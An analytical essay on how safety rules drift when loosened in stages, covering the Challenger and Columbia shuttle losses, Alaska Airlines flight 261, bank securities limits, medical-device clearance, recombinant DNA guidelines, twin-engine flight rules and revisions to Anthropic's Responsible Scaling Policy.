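Feynman found a similar change in the rules for the shuttle's main engines. NASA had apparently begun with the American aviation regulator's practice, which allows an engine to run for a given time only if two samples have each run for twice as long without failing. The regulator counts a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. In one of the shuttle's fuel pumps, the earliest blade cracks appeared after 1,375 seconds of running, adjusted for power. Under the original rule, the limit should have been no more than half that time, about 690 seconds, but NASA set it at 1,375.

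Officials answered that one set of blades had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, and half of that is 1,900, so 1,375 looked cautious. Feynman replied that two other sets that ran at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Officials also argued that only a complete break, not a crack, counted as a failure, and no blade had broken. Feynman admitted that this might be true, since inspectors could replace cracked blades between flights, but nobody had shown that cracks always grew slowly enough for that to work. Officials could still say they were following the rule of two, although they had changed what counted as a sample and what counted as a failure.

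Feynman blamed the flight schedule for the loosened criteria. Engineers couldn't work fast enough to meet the original criteria, so officials changed them "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments". But he found that this hadn't happened in the group that tested the shuttle's flight software. This separate group tested the software as if it were a demanding customer, and treated any error as serious, even though a test can't crash a shuttle. The group had found unexpected errors only about six times. Managers had recently suggested cutting these tests because they seemed unnecessary so late in the programme. Feynman thought NASA should refuse, because a small change in one part of a program can cause errors in another.

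The software group shows that standards don't have to decline, even in an agency under pressure. This is only one comparison, and software differs from rubber rings because a group can test a program thousands of times on the ground. But the people who judged the software hadn't written it, and their standard didn't depend on how earlier flights had turned out.

### Signals that looked like normal business

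The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996). People who repeatedly see something go wrong without a disaster come to regard it as normal. She told Times Higher Education that people inside an organisation can come to accept behaviour that outsiders see as deviant. By her account, managers didn't knowingly gamble with the crew's lives and mostly followed NASA's procedures.

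*System Effects*, Vaughan's later chapter on both shuttle accidents, gives several reasons why engineers did not recognize the warnings. Good flights followed bad ones, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. The two flights after the damage on 41-D, for example, had undamaged rings. Some warnings seemed unlikely to be repeated, such as the damage on 51-C, which Thiokol linked to the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Eventually the damage became routine. Only 2 of the first 9 flights had heat damage or leaks in these joints, but 9 of the last 10 before Challenger did. By then, damage seemed to show that the boosters were working as predicted.

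Vaughan also describes "structural secrecy." Headquarters depended on the booster engineers for its information and received their conclusions in shorter and shorter summaries, so it could miss a problem without anyone hiding it. NASA's chief engineer later told investigators that if he had known in 1982 that the seal had no reliable backup, he would have insisted on a new design immediately. Money and schedules also mattered. NASA stopped flights to repair faults that clearly could destroy a shuttle, but not to study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

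In 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank hit its wing. The designers had not allowed for falling foam either, yet shuttles had been coming home with foam damage for years. After Challenger, NASA began labeling familiar problems "in-family" so that staff could concentrate on unfamiliar ones. As a result, foam damage got less attention as it became more common. After a large piece fell off in October 2002, managers postponed the deadline for a solution twice, the second time until after Columbia's last flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares NASA's experience base to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to fit worse and worse damage.

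The two investigations reached different conclusions about how blameworthy this was. Feynman compared flying with eroded rings to Russian roulette, in which surviving one shot is little assurance of surviving the next. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that, unlike a roulette player, NASA's managers didn't know that death might be imminent. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan wrote most of the chapter that makes this objection, so it is mostly her own argument again.

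She is probably right about most of the managers, but some engineers saw the danger in advance. In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol wrote to his vice president that if a joint between segments failed as the nozzle joint on 51-B had, the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". That October, his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!" Ebeling came to think Thiokol should stop shipping boosters, but later admitted he hadn't told the right people. Those with the authority to stop the flights mostly heard that the risk was acceptable.

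### Pressure towards an edge that nobody can see

The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a more general explanation in 1997, which the course page *Rasmussen and practical drift* summarises. He pictured an organisation moving around inside a space with three edges. It crosses the first edge if it spends too much or produces too little, and goes out of business. It crosses the second if it gives its staff more work than they can cope with, and the third if it takes too much risk and has an accident. Managers push the organisation away from the first edge by cutting costs, and workers push it away from the second by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both tend to move it towards an accident.

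Managers see the accounts every month, and workers feel tired every day, but nobody can see exactly where the edge of safe operation is, and it can move when the equipment or the staff change. Unless someone deliberately pushes back, the organisation drifts towards that edge. Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* describes the same imbalance. An airline that services its aircraft less often can measure the money it saves, but not how much safety it has given up.

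His main example is Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in 2000. A long screw in the tail controlled the angle of the horizontal tailplane by driving a nut up and down. If mechanics didn't grease the screw, it wore away the nut's thread. The interval between greasings grew as follows.

| Year | What changed | Flight hours between greasings |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | The manufacturer's recommendation | 300 to 350 |
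| 1985 | Greasing at every second "B check", a regular service | 700 |
| 1987 | The airline did B checks less often | 1,000 |
| 1991 | After greasing had moved to the "A check", the airline did A checks less often | 1,200 |
| 1994 | The airline did A checks less often again | 1,600 |
| 1996 | Greasing every eight months, with no limit in hours | About 2,550 |

Dekker stresses that each extension made sense locally and broke no rule. The extensions were amendments in the strict sense, and committees of regulators, manufacturers and airlines shaped the standards behind them. The 1987, 1991 and 1994 amendments changed the schedule of a whole service, in which greasing the screw was one of many tasks. The people who approved them may never have asked how much grease the screw needed.

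The longer interval also made a missed greasing more serious. Investigators found no sign that mechanics had greased the screw properly at the last scheduled service, so it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. Under the original schedule, one missed service would have left it without fresh grease for about 600 or 700 hours.

Mechanics could have caught the wear by measuring how loose the nut was, but the airline had stretched the interval between those measurements too, from 2,500 hours to about 9,550. At the last measurement, in 1997, the looseness was at the permitted limit. Staff measured again, found less looseness, and returned the aircraft to service. Nobody had to keep a record of the measurements over time, so no one could see how fast the nut was wearing.

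A reporting system wouldn't necessarily have helped, because people report departures from the current rule. In 1984, a mechanic who skipped a measurement due at 2,500 hours could have reported it as an incident, but by 1996 going past 2,500 hours was ordinary practice. NASA's system had the same weakness, since staff tracked mainly the anomalies that fell outside earlier experience.

### Is drift only visible afterwards?

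After an accident, investigators work backwards through the records and find a chain of small steps leading to it. They rarely read the records of organisations that took similar steps and had no accident. In a passage quoted in *Rasmussen and practical drift*, Dekker himself warns that there may be as many departures from procedure before a safe result as before an accident. Another safety researcher, Erik Hollnagel, thinks drift usually leads to success, because people are gradually learning how to handle uncertainty.

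Suppose that 300 of 1,000 firms are drifting, that 2 percent of those have a serious accident, and that 1 percent of the other 700 do. Investigators will find drift behind 6 of the 13 accidents. They could easily conclude that drift leads to disaster, although 294 of the 300 drifting firms had no serious accident. Drift would still have doubled the risk, but investigators can't tell a doubled risk from an unchanged one unless they also count the firms that had no accident.

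The hindsight objection is stronger for Alaska Airlines than for NASA. Dekker mentions no written figure for the wear the airline's planners expected at each interval. NASA's engineers had designed the joint on the assumption that hot gas would never touch the rings, so a reviewer could have compared the damage with that fixed baseline after any flight. Engineers at Marshall and Thiokol also objected at the time, in dated memos that can't be a product of hindsight.

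But showing people the whole history wasn't enough either. On 19 August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a detailed briefing that listed every earlier case of erosion. They called for faster work on a solution but advised that it was safe to keep flying. NASA flew five more times before Challenger's last launch. The Presidential Commission concluded that the briefing had been detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight. But the commissioners knew about the accident, and the people who knew the joint best had told the managers at the briefing that they could keep flying.

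### What 24 safe flights prove

All 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last launch had returned safely, and managers took this as strong evidence that the shuttle was safe. According to Feynman, managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. The table shows how likely 24 safe flights in a row would be for different levels of risk per flight, assuming the risk was constant and independent between flights.

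| True chance of losing a shuttle on each flight | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% |
| 1 in 8.5 (about 12%) | 5% |

At 95 percent confidence, 24 safe flights rule out only a risk above about 12 percent per flight. Someone who began by thinking the managers' and engineers' estimates equally likely should, after those flights, give the managers' estimate a probability of only 56 percent. To show at 95 percent confidence that the risk was below 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions and NASA lost two, or about 1 in 68.

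Feynman also reports that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed. He thought 1 in 50 was a fair failure rate for mature designs. NASA officials answered that the shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

For rarer dangers, a clean record is even weaker evidence of safety. Under the original rule for the virus laboratories, the chance of a catastrophic escape was 1 in 10,000 a year, and after 25 amendments it was 1 in 920. The probability of fifty years without an escape would be 99.5 percent at the lower risk and about 95 percent at the higher one. Because these probabilities differ by less than five percentage points, an authority would have little basis for citing those fifty years as proof that its amendments had been safe.

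The authority's real evidence would be weaker still, because the rule kept changing. If it passed an amendment every two years, the latest version would have a record of only two years, and most of the fifty years would have been under stricter versions. Two years without an escape can only rule out an annual chance of escape above 78 percent. And if the catastrophe is one that nobody survives, any authority that still exists has never had one, however much risk it has taken.

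A clean record is good evidence of safety when the activity happens often enough. A type of airliner that has made a million flights without a crash almost certainly has a risk below 3 in a million per flight, if conditions haven't changed. The shuttle flew too few times to build up that kind of record, but as Feynman pointed out, a machine with a fairly high risk usually shows trouble before it fails completely. Heat had affected a secondary ring on 2 of the 24 flights. If a secondary ring affected by heat would hold nine times out of ten, NASA should have expected to lose about one shuttle in every 120 flights from this cause alone. For the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 to be right, the ring could have failed only about once in 8,000 times. NASA's engineers had written in 1980 that they didn't know whether the secondary ring would seal at all once the joint between two segments had opened.

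## What happened when real safety rules were loosened in stages?

Investigators studied the shuttle's rubber rings because Challenger broke apart. Regulators have loosened many other rules in stages, sometimes with good results. Commentators usually count two American cases as failures: the limit on banks' securities business, and the clearing of new medical devices by comparing them with old ones. They usually count two others as successes: the rules for genetic engineering in laboratories, and the limit on how far a twin-engine airliner may fly from an airport.

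The bank limit rose fivefold, from 5 to 25 percent, and the airliner limit rose 5.5-fold, from 60 to 330 minutes, so the size of the change doesn't explain the difference. Regulators had a decent reason for nearly every step in both cases.

### From 5 percent to 25 percent

American banks failed in waves from 1930 to 1933. In the Banking Act of 1933, Congress separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which sell new shares and bonds to investors. The four sections that did this are usually called the Glass-Steagall Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Glass-Steagall Act*, J.P. Morgan & Co. had to split into a commercial bank and a securities firm, Morgan Stanley.

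Section 20 of the Act stopped most large banks from affiliating with a company "engaged principally" in securities. Congress didn't say how much securities business a company could do before it met that description. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, set a limit in 1987, when several groups that owned banks asked to set up securities subsidiaries. Its *Revenue Limit on Bank-Ineligible Activities of Subsidiaries of Bank Holding Companies* (1996) recounts how the limit rose in steps to 25 percent of a subsidiary's revenue, counting only revenue from securities business that banks couldn't do themselves.

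| Year | Step | Reason the Federal Reserve gave |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Up to 5 percent of a subsidiary's revenue could come from restricted securities, of four types | Anything up to 5 to 10 percent was not "substantial", and starting low would give supervisors experience |
| 1989 | Up to 10 percent, and some groups could sell all kinds of bonds and shares | The figure was within the range it had accepted in 1987 |
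| 1993 | Subsidiaries could adjust the calculation for interest rates | Unusual interest rates had distorted the test |
| 1996 | Up to 25 percent, from March 1997 | Nine years of supervision, and changes in the market |
| 1997 | Removal of many "firewalls" between the subsidiary and the bank | They were burdensome or duplicated other laws |

Changes in the market justified some increase in the limit, but not 25 percent in particular. Selling risky bonds earns much higher fees than selling safe short-term debt, so a subsidiary could reach 10 percent without doing more business. Brokers' commissions, which counted as unrestricted revenue, had also fallen. No opponent disputed either point. To defend 25 percent, the Federal Reserve argued that a company doing three-quarters of its business elsewhere was not principally a securities firm, and noted that New York's bank regulator already read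 the same words the same way. The Securities Industry Association replied that a quarter of a company's business must be substantial, and that the new limit could make section 20 meaningless.

The Federal Reserve did use a kind of fixed baseline. It asked whether a 25 percent limit would have let banks join up with the securities firms of the 1920s, which had worried Congress in 1933. It thought not, because firms that earned more than 25 percent of their revenue this way were common then, though it admitted that the data were "sketchy". But it used this baseline to interpret a phrase in the law, not to measure risk. It said that even proof that the business was safe couldn't justify a limit of 100 percent, because Congress had already decided when the risk was too great. It considered the danger separately, under another law, and concluded from nine years of supervision that banks could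 manage it.

The notice announcing the 25 percent limit appeared on 30 December 1996, and on 8 January 1997 the Federal Reserve proposed rescinding many of the firewalls, the restrictions that kept a subsidiary's losses away from its bank. In the Federal Register (1997), it acknowledged that a bank's potential exposure to its securities affiliate would increase, and it required the banks to hold strong capital in return. The capital requirement was a real safeguard, but the two changes interacted like the filter and the incinerator in the laboratory example, because losses at a larger securities business could do more harm to a bank that had fewer firewalls to protect it.

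Only two of the 29 comments on the firewalls opposed removing them. Congress then repealed section 20 in 1999. The Securities Industry Association had warned in 1996 that a higher limit would leave banks with little reason to support a reform law, so at least one interested party expected the amendment to make such a law less likely.

### Did it contribute to 2008?

The bank limit counts as a failure only if loosening it helped cause the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, or made it worse. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the erosion and repeal of the separation between commercial and investment banking were "probably not the primary cause" of the boom and crash in housing. Home loans had always been a core business of commercial banks. The Act had never stopped other lenders from making bad loans, or investment banks from turning them into securities. Congress also left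 in place the section that restricted banks' purchases of mortgage securities that lacked a government-sponsored guarantee.

The best evidence on the other side is a European Central Bank study, which the Congressional Research Service also describes. It found that securities issued by groups that included a commercial bank defaulted significantly more often than those from independent investment banks. The likely reason is that these newcomers underestimated risk to win market share. Strict enforcement of the old separation would have kept them out, but other newcomers might have underestimated risk too.

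The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that the Glass-Steagall Act wouldn't have averted the financial crisis. *Did the 'Repeal' of Glass-Steagall Have Any Role in the Financial Crisis?* has the subtitle "Not Guilty; Not Even Close". Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve during the crisis, has argued that the old law would have prevented JPMorgan from buying the failing investment bank Bear Stearns.

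Much of this dispute is about what Congress did in 1999. By then, the limit was already 25 percent and many of the firewalls were gone, so the repeal changed less than it would have in 1986. Fortune (2015) describes the repeal as the culmination of decades of deregulation, not a single event that caused the crisis. That claim is harder to test than one about the repeal alone, but it is the relevant one. On the available evidence, the loosening probably made some mortgage lending worse, but the crisis would probably have happened without it.

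### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets companies sell many medical devices without proving that they are safe and effective. Under a procedure called 510(k), a company can instead show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already cleared. This rule can loosen without being amended, because every clearance adds a device that later companies can use for comparison.

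Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg's *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013) traced this process for the ASR hip, which had a metal ball moving inside a metal cup, and found 95 different devices in its ancestry. The ancestry branches rather than running through 95 successive steps, because a company can claim equivalence to several earlier devices, or to parts of them. A new implant can therefore combine parts that each resemble a familiar one but have never been used together in a patient.

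Ardaugh and colleagues point out that many of the earlier devices in such ancestries were never assessed for safety and effectiveness, and that surgeons had stopped using some of them because of poor results. This makes the problem worse than biocreep, in which each new drug must at least pass a trial against the previous one. It also weakens the usual remedy, because comparing the ASR with its earliest ancestor would have helped little if nobody had measured how well that ancestor worked.

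Australia's national registry of joint replacements showed a high rate of repeat operations for the ASR implant after nine months, and the rate got much worse over time, according to Ardaugh and colleagues, as quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. DePuy, the manufacturer, recalled the ASR in 2010. A clinical trial might have revealed the problem before thousands of patients received the implant.

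According to Infection Control Today, companies can still use a voluntarily recalled device as the comparison for a new one unless the FDA ordered the recalled device's removal or a court found that its maker had misbranded or misrepresented it. A device with a known failure can therefore support new clearances.

Ardaugh and colleagues chose the ASR hip because it had failed, so this one case can't show how often the clearance procedure goes wrong. Many devices have reached patients by the same route without a scandal. The FDA's stricter procedure, premarket approval, would not have guaranteed a better result. Rita Redberg, the article's senior author, told her university, UCSF (2013), that companies don't always have to run randomised trials for premarket approval either.

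### Genes in bacteria

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources, usually to put a gene from one species into another. In 1973, some of them worried that they might accidentally make a harmless bacterium dangerous. They asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments, and in 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California to discuss precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, issued guidelines in 1976.

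Talbot describes the original rule in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. It banned some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists work through glove ports in airtight cabinets. For some work, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that would probably die if they escaped. NIH then loosened the rule repeatedly, and Johnson (1982) lists the main steps in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*.

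| Date | What NIH changed |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lowered containment for most experiments and exempted those it judged least hazardous |
| January 1980 | Lowered containment for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain used in about 80 percent of studies, and let many scientists report only to a local committee |
| November 1980 | Lowered containment for experiments with other host cells |
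| July 1981 | Exempted research with K-12 from the guidelines |
| April 1982 | Simplified the guidelines and lowered requirements again |

NIH revised the rules in 1978 mainly for scientific reasons. A meeting of experts at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding foreign genes couldn't make it cause disease. NIH also paid for experiments to assess the risks, and Talbot says these provided part of the support for later changes. The K-12 exemption followed a letter from representatives of the local safety committees, which had been reviewing the K-12 work.

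NIH kept some safeguards and added others while it loosened the rules. In 1978, it expanded its advisory committee, which had consisted of scientists and two lay members, to 25 voting members, and required at least six to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Each local committee had to include at least two people from outside its institution. Proposed changes had to be published at least 30 days before the advisory committee discussed them in an open meeting. In 1981, two scientists, Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, proposed making the guidelines voluntary and ending all penalties. The advisory committee eventually voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and kept prior review for certain experiments.

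Talbot wrote in 1983 that scientists had made millions of recombinant DNA clones in thousands of laboratories, and that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. This is strong evidence that ordinary experiments were safe, but weaker evidence about unusual ones, because we can learn little about the risk of first cloning the gene for a deadly toxin from a million harmless copies of insulin genes. So it made sense for NIH to keep reviewing selected experiments.

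Later changes didn't all loosen the rules either. NIH (2024) clarified the minimum containment for organisms with gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a population faster than normal inheritance would. It also gave local committees more duties.

### Two engines over an ocean

From 1953, American rules kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport, so that a plane that lost one engine could land before the other failed. An airline could ask for more time, up to 75 minutes in the Caribbean, according to *ETOPS Redefined* (Chiles, 2007). ETOPS is the industry's name for the programme that lets twin-engine planes fly farther from an airport.

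| Year | Longest diversion time | Main reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 120 minutes | Jet engines had become far more reliable over decades |
| 1988 | 180 minutes | Further evidence of reliability |
| 1994 | 138 minutes, for operators approved for 120 | A 15 percent extension under set criteria |
| 2000 | 207 minutes, for operators approved for 180 | Another 15 percent extension, for the Boeing 777 |
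| 2007 | No general ceiling of 180 minutes | Approval up to the aircraft's design limit |
| 2011 | 330 minutes, for the Boeing 777 | Approval of the individual aircraft type |

The dates up to 2000 come largely from documents published by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, and the later ones from AeroXplorer's *How ETOPS Changed Long-Haul Flying Forever*. In 2014, European regulators approved the Airbus A350 to fly routes up to 370 minutes from the nearest diversion airport. Money was a reason for loosening the rule throughout. On the Boston to Paris route, a twin-engine Boeing 767 burned about 7,000 pounds less fuel an hour than the three-engine plane it replaced.

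Regulators tied longer diversions to better engines. MiGFlug's *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim*, an enthusiast's history, gives the standard as fewer than one engine shutdown in flight per 50,000 engine-hours for 180 minutes, and fewer than one per 100,000 for anything longer. Simple arithmetic shows why this matters. Call the shutdown rate r per hour and the diversion time T hours. One of the two engines fails with probability 2r in any hour, and the other then fails during the diversion with probability rT. The chance of losing both is therefore

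2r × rT = 2r²T

At 180 minutes and one shutdown per 50,000 hours, the risk is about 1 in 420 million per hour of flight, if the plane is always as far from an airport as the rule allows. At 330 minutes and one shutdown per 100,000 hours, it is about 1 in 910 million. The permitted time nearly doubled, but the risk fell by more than half, because halving the shutdown rate divides the risk by four. An older engine with one shutdown per 40,000 hours would have been riskier under the original 60-minute rule than the newer engine is at 330 minutes.

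The formula assumes that the engines fail independently. In 2001, an Air Transat Airbus A330 lost both engines over the Atlantic because a fuel leak emptied its tanks. The pilots glided to the Azores, and everyone survived. More reliable engines don't protect against that kind of failure or a fire in the hold, so regulators also looked at equipment that has to last for the whole diversion, such as fire suppression and electrical generators.

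According to Air & Space's *Old Faithful*, regulators at first also wanted 12 to 24 months of proven reliability before allowing more time. Boeing later persuaded the FAA to approve the 777 for 180 minutes on the day of its first delivery, but European regulators held their airlines to 120 minutes for a year. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) partly tightened the rules by applying new requirements to passenger aircraft with more than two engines.

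### What separated the cases

| | Bank limit | Hip implant | Recombinant DNA | Twin-engine airliners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How failures appeared | As rare crises, perhaps decades apart | Within months, in patients who already had the implant | No harm in millions of clones, plus deliberate risk experiments | As engine shutdowns, several a year in a large fleet |
| What each step had to satisfy | The words "engaged principally" | Similarity to earlier devices | Expert judgment, on a fixed scale of containment | A maximum shutdown rate, stricter for longer diversions |
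| Whether people could undo it | Legally yes, but hard once firms had merged | Sales yes, implants only by another operation | The rule yes, an escaped organism perhaps not | Yes, one airline or aircraft type at a time |
| Who would be harmed | Depositors, taxpayers and the wider public | Patients | Laboratory staff first, then the public | Passengers and crew, at great cost to the airline |

Frequent small failures are useful only if the people deciding on the next step learn about them. Patients with the ASR needed repeat operations soon enough for a registry to notice, but the FDA judged a device by whether it resembled an earlier one, not by how patients with the earlier one were doing. Airlines had to count engine shutdowns and stay within a limit before they could fly farther. A fleet of 100 twin-engine planes, each flying ten hours a day, would have about seven shutdowns a year if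 its engines just met the stricter standard, and about fifteen if they shut down twice as often. A regulator could notice that difference within a year or two, without any plane losing both engines.

NASA's managers also had many small failures to learn from, since the rings came back burned on flight after flight. But they raised the amount of damage they would accept, whereas the aviation regulators demanded fewer shutdowns as they allowed longer diversions. This contrast is the strongest argument for a fixed performance target, but a target can also be the wrong one. The Federal Reserve had an exact number that supervisors could check every quarter, but a subsidiary's share of revenue from restricted securities is a poor measure of how much the subsidiary could lose.

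NIH had no numerical target and did well, so a target may not be essential. Its containment scale still made each loosening easy to see, because anyone could tell that an experiment had moved from P3 to P2. NIH revised its rules often, so it could also have moved the experiment back to P3. After 2008, by contrast, Congress passed different restrictions rather than restoring the repealed sections of the Glass-Steagall Act. These included a general ban on banks and their affiliates trading securities for their own profit.

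The people a mistake would harm also had very different roles in the decisions. Laboratory staff would probably have been the first to fall ill from a dangerous bacterium, and NIH gave outsiders seats on its committees. An airline would lose its aircraft and many of its customers in a crash. The Federal Reserve received 42 comments on the 25 percent limit, 26 from banks and their trade groups and one from a community group. Patients with hip implants had no comparable role in clearing the ASR.

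Four cases can't show which of these differences mattered. If four unrelated yes-or-no features were assigned by coin toss in each case, there would be about a 23 percent chance that at least one was present in both successes and absent from both failures. The aviation case is the best explained because the mathematics shows how the safeguard worked. NIH may have succeeded simply because the danger it feared in most experiments never existed.

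### Cases that people choose by their endings

People remember the bank limit because a crisis followed. In 2006, a commentator could have described the same steps as careful modernisation, since the limit had started low and years of supervision had passed without disaster. An early review by the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, had found that the securities subsidiaries didn't harm their parent companies' finances, though it couldn't yet evaluate some other issues.

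The Federal Reserve's nine quiet years, like the shuttle's 24 safe flights, were weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. The Fed's records were good evidence about everyday losses and rule-breaking, but they provided almost no evidence about the event that Congress feared in 1933.

The airliners' record has the same weakness as evidence about the rarest failure, the independent loss of both engines. The falling number of single-engine shutdowns is stronger evidence that ETOPS worked.

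To find out how often staged loosening goes wrong, researchers would have to list rules by how regulators changed them, before looking at what happened next. The list would have to include rules that regulators refused to loosen, along with many routine cases, such as limits on food additives or lift inspections. Even then, it would contain too few catastrophes to measure the risk of one, so researchers would also need records of smaller failures. NIH now proposes to collect such records. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August and open until 19 October, contains a draft policy that would replace the recombinant DNA guidelines, extend oversight to other biological hazards, reduce it for low-risk research, and create a national centre to analyse laboratory accidents and near-misses.

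## How have AI developers' own safety rules changed from version to version?

Unlike the Federal Reserve and NIH, which wrote rules for others, companies that build advanced AI write their own safety rules, judge whether they have kept them, and can amend them without outside approval. Most of these rules require a company to have certain safeguards in place before going further if a model becomes capable of some dangerous task, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, surveyed twelve companies with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve policies had provisions for updates, but only eight had conditions for halting a model's development.

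Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first of these policies in September 2023. It also publishes a changelog, so outsiders can follow each amendment.

### Seven revisions in 32 months

The original Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, was a stricter set for models that could give real help with biological weapons. Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach a new level before the safeguards were ready. The table draws on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and on Anthropic's (2026) update log.

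| Version | Tightened or added | Loosened or dropped | Reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards | Full tests after six months of improvements instead of three; a fixed margin before each threshold; automatic safeguards for AI that can copy itself | Rushed tests were worse, and fixed methods went out of date |
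| 2.1, March 2025 | A threshold for help to state weapons programmes | A promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance | Capabilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Nothing | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main dangers didn't depend on theft |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports, public safety goals, outside review in some cases | The commitment to pause; stronger future safeguards became recommendations to the industry | One company's pause might not make the world safer |
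| 3.1 to 3.3, April and May 2026 | More power over outside reviews for a trust that oversees the company | Nothing openly, though Anthropic redefined two thresholds | Clearer wording and a better fit to the danger |

Before releasing version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed its lapses. One was finishing its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The extra days had improved the tests, so Anthropic extended the deadline to six months.

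The original policy also required a safety buffer. Tests had to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective computing power short of a threshold, counting better training methods as well as more chips. Anthropic had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and it concluded that nobody could yet measure such a gap with confidence. Version 2.0 required only an argument that a model was "sufficiently far" from the threshold. Anthropic was probably right that the number was less precise than it looked, but after the change outsiders could not tell whether the margin was sixfold or twofold.

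The May 2025 amendment is the smallest in the table. The security standard already excluded insiders working for the most sophisticated states from the threats it covered, and the amendment excluded other sophisticated insiders too. Anthropic's argument is plausible, since a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its safeguards) could give far more people access to a dangerous model than an employee who stole it could. But Anthropic made this argument in the month it first activated the ASL-3 safeguards, when a lower standard was most useful to it.

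Anthropic's records make it easier to see what changed in each version of its policy than how much the policy has changed overall. Anthropic links marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but none for the larger changes in 2.0 and 3.0. The changelog records differences from the previous version, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the policy since the previous report, so a reader who wants to know how version 3.3 differs from 1.0 has to work it out themselves.

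### How the pause became conditional

The first version of Anthropic's safety policy already had an exception for competitors. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the AI policy institute GovAI, traces how it grew. In 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Under version 2.0, it could loosen them if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate.

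Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors didn't match them. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy starts from weaker ones and promises to raise them in two situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it can too. If just one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it promises a significant effort but not necessarily a delay.

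These promises leave out the most likely case, in which a competitor is close behind and its safeguards are weak or impossible for outsiders to assess. They also set a high standard of proof, so uncertainty about competitors counts in favour of going ahead. Suppose Anthropic has five rivals at the frontier, and each has an 80 percent chance of having strong safeguards. The chance that all five do is about 33 percent, so Anthropic would have no duty to match them, even though most of them probably had strong safeguards.

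Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced the new version. First, the tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had moved slowly, which weakened the hope that crossing a threshold would prompt wider action. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. RAND, an American research organisation, had described its highest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible".

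These changes rest on an argument about collective action. If one careful developer pauses and the others don't, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The argument has some force, but it depends on Anthropic being safer than whichever developer would replace it, which Anthropic isn't well positioned to judge.

### One more small step, or an open break?

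Anthropic presented version 3.0 as an open break, calling it a comprehensive rewrite and explaining it in public. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work, acknowledged that its biggest change was moving away from the implied promise to pause. Anthropic says it also considered keeping the promise but defining the higher safety levels, which were still undefined, so loosely that it would never have to pause. That would have undone the rule more gradually and been much harder to notice.

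The break was very large compared with the 2023 policy, under which only an extreme emergency could release Anthropic from its promise, but smaller compared with version 2.2, which already had the wider exception. Williams and Freund cite that exception as one reason they worry less than others about Anthropic dropping the pause. Yet they also report that many people had believed the promise was binding, and that Anthropic hadn't corrected them. The October 2024 amendment therefore seems to have gone unnoticed by much of the audience, and then to have made the February 2026 amendment look less drastic.

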